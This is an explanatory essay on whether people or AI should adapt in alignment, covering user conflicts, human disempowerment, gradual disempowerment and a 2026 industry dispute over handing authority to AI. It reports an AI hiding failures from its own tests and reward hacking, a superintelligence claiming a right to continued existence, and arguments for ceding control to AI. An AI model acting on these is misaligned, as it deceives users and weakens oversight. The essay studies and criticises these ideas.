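**Affected third parties** have no place in the cycle. Suppose a café manager asks for a TODO app that records how long each employee takes over each task. The assistant confirms the request, the manager chooses where to store the data, and a test shows that the timings are accurate. The employees have not agreed to any of this. Shen and colleagues' definition of "humans" includes people like them, but they take no part in the conversation. Their protection would have to come from outside the cycle, for example from employment law or an audit, which Ji and colleagues place under governance.

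Users may also disagree with each other. Terry and colleagues briefly discuss teams that use an AI system together, whose members have to align with one another as well as with the system. One member could collect everyone's wishes and write the specification, or the system could help the group reach agreement. The system could then explain the result to each member at a suitable level, such as with a diagram for the programmer and a worked example for the accountant.

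This would help where people have misunderstood each other or haven't thought of an option they would all like. It would help less where their interests conflict. If one flatmate wants a shared list to show who has skipped the washing-up, and the flatmate who skips it does not, clarifying questions won't produce a specification that suits both. Somebody has to decide whose wish counts, or find a rule that both accept as fair. Terry and colleagues distinguish interfaces for groups, which interest them, from pluralistic alignment, which tries to build the moral values of different people and cultures into a model. They think the two could complement each other, but neither a good interface nor a model that accounts for both flatmates' values would resolve this kind of conflict.

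Helping users get what they want is not enough when their goals are harmful. A man might ask for a TODO app that secretly sends him his partner's location. Better specification alignment would help the assistant understand his request more accurately, better process alignment would let him choose how to hide the tracking, and better evaluation alignment would help him confirm that it works. He would consider a refusal a failure, though almost anyone else would consider it the right response. Gabriel's proposal to align AI with values rather than instructions or intentions was meant for cases like this.

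A deceptive system undermines all three parts of alignment because each relies partly on what the system reports, including the tests it writes for its own code. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that clarifying requests, stating uncertainty and having the system correct its own mistakes could together guard against reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing what people wanted. This should help when a system is careless or overconfident. But stating uncertainty offers little protection against a system that has learned to hide its failures, since it can also leave them out of the doubts it reports. The user of the TODO app can check more reliably by closing the window, reopening it and seeing whether the list is still there.

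## Who should adapt to whom

A user who closes and reopens the TODO app after every change, because the assistant sometimes loses the list, has adapted to a fault that the developer could have fixed. People clearly do adapt to AI in ways like this. Whether they should is a separate question, and Shen and colleagues mostly approach it by pointing out that people change. Their argument for including people in alignment has roughly four steps:

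1. People's preferences and values change over time.
2. Using AI is one of the things that change them.
3. A system aligned to a fixed record of what people want will therefore stop fitting them.
4. So alignment has to cover the human side as well as the AI.

Few people would dispute the first step. For the second, Shen and colleagues cite Dautenhahn and others, who wrote that "our use of technology changes who we are and how we think". Studies so far, however, have found clearer changes in skill and judgement than in values. The third step assumes that the target consists of preferences. If the target were factual accuracy, for example, it wouldn't change when people's tastes changed.

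The fourth step is the weakest. If preferences changed only with age or fashion, developers could keep up by collecting new feedback, and only the AI would need to adjust. But the second step shows that AI also influences preferences, so a system that tracks them can succeed by changing them, as the recommender did with Bob. This influence doesn't by itself mean that people should adapt to AI, because the remedy might still lie entirely on the AI's side, such as a limit on how far it may influence anyone. Similarly, patients build up a tolerance to some painkillers, and doctors have to allow for this when they prescribe them.

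The argument establishes that researchers have to study how people change. We need the further premise that people are better off if they learn to understand and check AI to conclude that they should also do so, but that premise is easy to defend. The conclusion that people should change their values requires a reason to think the new values are better, and the fact that values change isn't such a reason.

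Some critics accept that the human side is worth studying but deny that it is part of alignment. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) considers the objection that getting people and AI to complement each other is workflow design, a job for specialists in human-computer interaction or organisations. It cites studies in which teams of people and AI failed to beat the better of the two working alone unless someone had deliberately structured the collaboration. These studies show that the work matters, but they don't establish who should do it. Still, the label can affect who is expected to act. If a hospital's doctors do badly with a diagnostic AI, calling this misalignment suggests that the developer should fix it, while calling it poor workflow design suggests that the hospital should.

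### The AI should do the adjusting

The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that an autonomous system "needs to align its values with those of the humans in its environment" (quoted in Shen et al.). The case for this view is that AI systems exist to serve people, and that developers choose to build them while many of the people affected have no say. A job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm never agreed to use it, so it would be odd to ask the applicant to adapt.

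Russell's demand concerns values, so it leaves room for people to change how they act. In a cooperative game from a paper he co-wrote, for example, a person makes one staple and one paperclip to teach a robot what they want. His view is harder to apply when the AI has already changed somebody, because it doesn't specify whether the system should serve what that person wanted before the change or what they want after it.

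### Adapting in skill but not in values

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer a way to separate acceptable changes from harmful ones. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could persuade them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their view.

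By this definition, losing a skill or deferring to an AI isn't always harmful. For example, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. But Sharma and colleagues think people have to discover their own values, so an AI that replaced a user's values with its own would disempower the user even if the aim was to help.

Four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The most common severe risk, distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and health than in technical ones. Some users had sent messages that the AI wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The ratings mostly measure potential harm, because researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person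 values or does next.

Skills and values are harder to separate when people need a skill to judge what the AI has done. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering if the person needed it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. A programmer who can no longer debug may be disempowered in this sense, since they can't tell whether the code does what they intended.

### Changing how people think

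Li and Song, in *Co-Alignment*, reject the idea that human thinking should be a fixed constraint on AI. They attribute three assumptions to reinforcement learning from human feedback: that people's preferences are close to the best possible objectives, that they are stable and coherent enough to serve as a target, and that a successful AI conforms to the limits of human thought. Their best example is Go, where experts at first dismissed some of AlphaGo's moves as errors. A program trained to play only moves that experts liked would not have found those moves, and players would have had less to learn from it.

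However, developers don't need the first assumption. A restaurant can cook what a customer orders without believing it is the best possible dinner, because the choice belongs to the customer. The Go example also keeps the goal fixed, since winning is the goal for both the player and the program. It is a good reason to let AI change how people pursue their goals, but not to let it change the goals themselves. Li and Song's experiment doesn't support changing people's goals either, because a neural network played the part of the human.

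*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) treats the person and the AI as a single cognitive system. AI often selects what a person sees and frames their options before they start to deliberate. Older theories of automation assume that a human supervisor can take back control when something goes wrong. Gutoreva and colleagues think this assumption fails when the tool has changed the way the supervisor thinks. Comparing several search results involves some checking, but a person who reads one fluent answer may feel that they understand it without being able to check it.

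They therefore propose "co-regulation", in which people keep responsibility for goals and value judgements, the AI does large-scale analysis, and each constrains the other. They worry less about lost skills than about people handing over work without deciding which parts to keep.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework. Many of their practical suggestions, such as showing sources, stating uncertainty and prompting users to verify important answers, are also demands on the AI, so a supporter of one-way alignment could accept them. Unlike other parts of the self, an AI assistant is something a company can change overnight. This seems to make outside control of the system more important, but Gutoreva and colleagues want to shift attention away from it.

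### Values that people and AI shape together

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask people to adopt new values, whereas Li and Song only want them to think differently. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues argue that a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain, would have no reason to keep conventional human values and would ask for rights such as privacy and continued existence. They conclude that people and AI should develop shared values, a process the paper calls "super co-alignment".

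The proposal's first draft includes principles for people, such as empathy and respect for an AI's privacy; principles for AI, such as altruism and ensuring safety; and shared principles, such as mutual trust. People would oversee AI by making the final decisions, and red lines would protect human safety. People and AI would start designing values together only once AI was capable enough to take part.

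Zeng and colleagues think that such an agreement would give a superintelligence good reasons to live in harmony with people, though they accept that nothing could guarantee it. There is also a moral case for some of their principles, because people might owe something to an AI that had interests. But an AI's power is not a reason to think its values are right. A bully is easier to live with if his victims adopt his opinions, but that doesn't mean they should adopt them. And an AI that was free to discard human values could presumably discard the values it shared with people too.

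### Targets that don't follow behaviour

Two other papers avoid the argument for mutual adaptation at its third step, because they don't want AI to follow people's observed behaviour in the first place. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, describe alignment as adjusting a model's parameters *θ* to bring it closer to a target *ω*, for example by solving

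$$\min_\theta \| f(\theta) - g(\omega) \|$$

The functions *f* and *g* map the model and the target into the same space so that the distance between them is meaningful. Alignment is empirical if *ω* is observed human behaviour, and prescriptive if *ω* comes from axioms set in advance. Rodemann and colleagues oppose empirical alignment before deployment because the biases it introduces at that stage are hard to separate from the rest of the model, but they accept it after deployment.

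More data won't remove most of these biases. Suppose half of all users want short answers and are twice as likely as the rest to leave a rating. Two thirds of the raters will then want short answers, whether there are 300 raters or 3 million.

Rodemann and colleagues also argue that people are better at stating sensible rules than at following them. They cite a 2024 study in which the preferences people showed in conversations with language models differed from those they had stated in a survey. The participants may have failed to live up to their principles, or they may have learned something from the conversations, like the user who discovered a need for due dates. Axioms fixed in advance would correct such failures, but they would also ignore anything the participants had learned.

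Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, propose a "floor" that applies whatever users prefer, under which AI should pursue competence within the limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. AI can still adapt to users in language and local conventions, and on real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation. They treat honesty as a limit because an AI judged only by results might learn to lie for people's benefit. For example, it might exaggerate when describing a treatment to make a patient more likely to keep taking it.

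They distrust preferences partly because people say they want honest AI but reward it for agreeing with them. They also argue that some majority values keep societies dysfunctional, but part of their evidence doesn't support this. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. That measures how widespread people think the practice is, and many of them may resent it. Their figure on bribery is more relevant, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable.

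Critics might call this floor a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it has an external test. For example, accuracy is tested against reality and competence against outcomes. However, they let the user's goal determine which outcomes count, so the test of competence still depends on the user's preferences. The floor would stop a recommender from converting Bob with false stories, but it wouldn't settle whether Derek's assistant should push him into poetry.

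A hypothetical case makes the practical differences between these positions easier to see. A teacher has marked essays with an AI assistant for two years. She now marks faster, but she struggles to mark without it and has come to prefer the tidy, cautious essays it scores highly.

| Position | What it would probably recommend |
|---|---|
| The AI should do the adjusting | Change the assistant until its scores match her standards, once somebody has decided whether to use her old ones or her new ones |
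| Skills may change, but AI shouldn't steer values | Accept the faster marking, but find out whether she endorses her new taste and can still judge an essay herself |
| Human thinking isn't a fixed constraint | Test whether her new taste is an improvement before trying to reverse it |
| AI is part of the self | Treat the two as one marker, and have her mark some essays before she sees the assistant's scores |
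| The target shouldn't follow behaviour | Hold the assistant to published marking criteria, whatever she has come to like |

Super co-alignment has no row because its shared values are meant for much more capable AI.

### Who carries the burden and who sets the terms

Asking people to adapt can excuse developers too easily. If an assistant often gets dates wrong and a million users each spend ten minutes learning to check them, that adds up to about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work, spent on a fault the developer might fix once. The burden also falls unevenly. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that people who know little about AI may end up more dependent on it than others.

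Shen and colleagues think that adapting to AI gives people power, because those who understand a system can notice risky behaviour and stop it. This is a good reply for faults that developers haven't found or don't yet know how to fix. But drivers have to learn to drive, and manufacturers are still responsible for brakes that fail. The objection is therefore a reason not to use human adaptation as a substitute for repairs, but it doesn't weaken the case for teaching people about AI.

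Developers also choose most of what people adapt to. When a company changes how its coding assistant plans its work, users have to change their routines, usually without being asked. They can switch to a competitor, but the more they have adapted, the harder it is to leave. Defenders can answer that somebody always sets the terms, and that it is better to set them openly. Kazeev and Phan want each version of their floor published with reasons, so that affected communities, researchers and regulators can challenge it. They add that feedback training is less democratic than it sounds, since it follows "whichever preferences annotation budgets happened to sample". A public rule is better than a hidden one, but people who can object to a rule may still be unable to change it.

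The hardest objection to answer is that adaptation can weaken the judgement people need to supervise AI. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. Even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the more disempowering ones. If developers train on such ratings, the AI helps produce the approval that is supposed to keep it in check. Sharma and colleagues also mention a more innocent explanation for the ratings, which is that many people may simply like to defer.

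Nobody's judgement is free of influence, since parents, teachers and newspapers shape it too. Researchers can also reduce the problem by asking people again some weeks later, or by comparing them with people who don't use AI. That comparison will become harder as AI use spreads. Go has decades of recorded games from before superhuman programs existed, but few other activities have a comparable record.

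### Gradual disempowerment

A society can also adapt badly to AI while each person is content with their own system. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They use "alignment" for societies as well as AI, meaning the degree to which a system satisfies what people want. Their argument makes six claims:

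1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
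5. Problems spread between systems, for instance when companies use economic power to influence laws that then make them richer.
6. If enough systems drift in this way, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps even to survive.

The economy is an example of implicit alignment. Companies need people both as customers and as workers, because consumer spending is about 70% of US output and about 60% of output pays for labour. By the same logic, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

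No one has to intend this result. A firm that insists on having people approve every investment may lose to one that lets AI decide, so each manager who hands more decisions to AI is responding sensibly to competition. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough to stop this process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. Sharma and colleagues describe a possible earlier stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams no longer act on their own values, important work could stop reflecting human values before AI replaces anyone.

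The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which is open to dispute. Many countries support pensioners and disabled people whose labour the economy doesn't need, which suggests that votes and laws can protect people who lack economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that working taxpayers fund this support and many of them expect to need it one day. Nobody knows whether political rights would last in a society where hardly anyone worked because, as they point out, we have never seen these systems run without human participation.

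If they are right, helping people adapt could do harm as well as good. Teaching managers to hand more decisions to AI would speed up the process, but teaching them which decisions to keep might slow it down.

### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over authority would be irrational or even unethical.

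Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would really want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

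Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reported that he opposes handing government over to AI but thinks AI should have more freedom in many specific tasks, such as driving. He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei pointed to his earlier essays and interviews supporting democratic oversight. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks on the topic. Axios stood by its report.

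Commentators read Amodei's denial differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls the Axios framing uncharitable and finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He also thinks no AI company has a workable alternative to a handover, apart from not building superintelligence. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

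In an October lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), OpenAI's Dean Ball said that people in the industry expect AI to take over running society. He was giving his own views, not the company's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that they expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who told her that rule by AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other.

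On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

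These statements support different answers about who should adapt. The remarks by Alexandr Wang and Elon Musk come from Mills's first report.

| Who | Statement | Position it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees, according to Axios | People should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent AI | People adapt by giving up decisions, which goes further than Zeng and colleagues, who keep final decisions with people |
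| Amodei, in November | AI may complete many tasks but should not govern | People change how they work and keep authority over what society values |
| Wang, Meta's AI chief | Society should not accept a "handover" to AI | AI stays answerable to people, which is closest to making the AI do the adjusting |
| Altman and Brockman | AI's capability should stay within limits relative to people | AI development waits for people, who can raise the limits by becoming more capable |
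| Musk | People will be "like pet Labradors" next to superintelligence | A prediction, though his support for boosting the brain with computers fits the view that human thinking isn't fixed |
| Ball | The industry expects a handover, and people should reject it | People should not adapt to an outcome just because others call it inevitable |

Castro observes that Amodei and Altman are closer than the argument suggests. Altman has called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and both companies sell systems that do more and more work on their own. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a cancer drug or a parliament, but many decisions fall in between. An AI that ranks patients for surgery completes a task but also determines who waits. The doctors are still in charge as long as they have the time and skill to understand the ranking and overrule it. Otherwise,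 they have handed the decision over, even if the hospital's rules still give them the final say.
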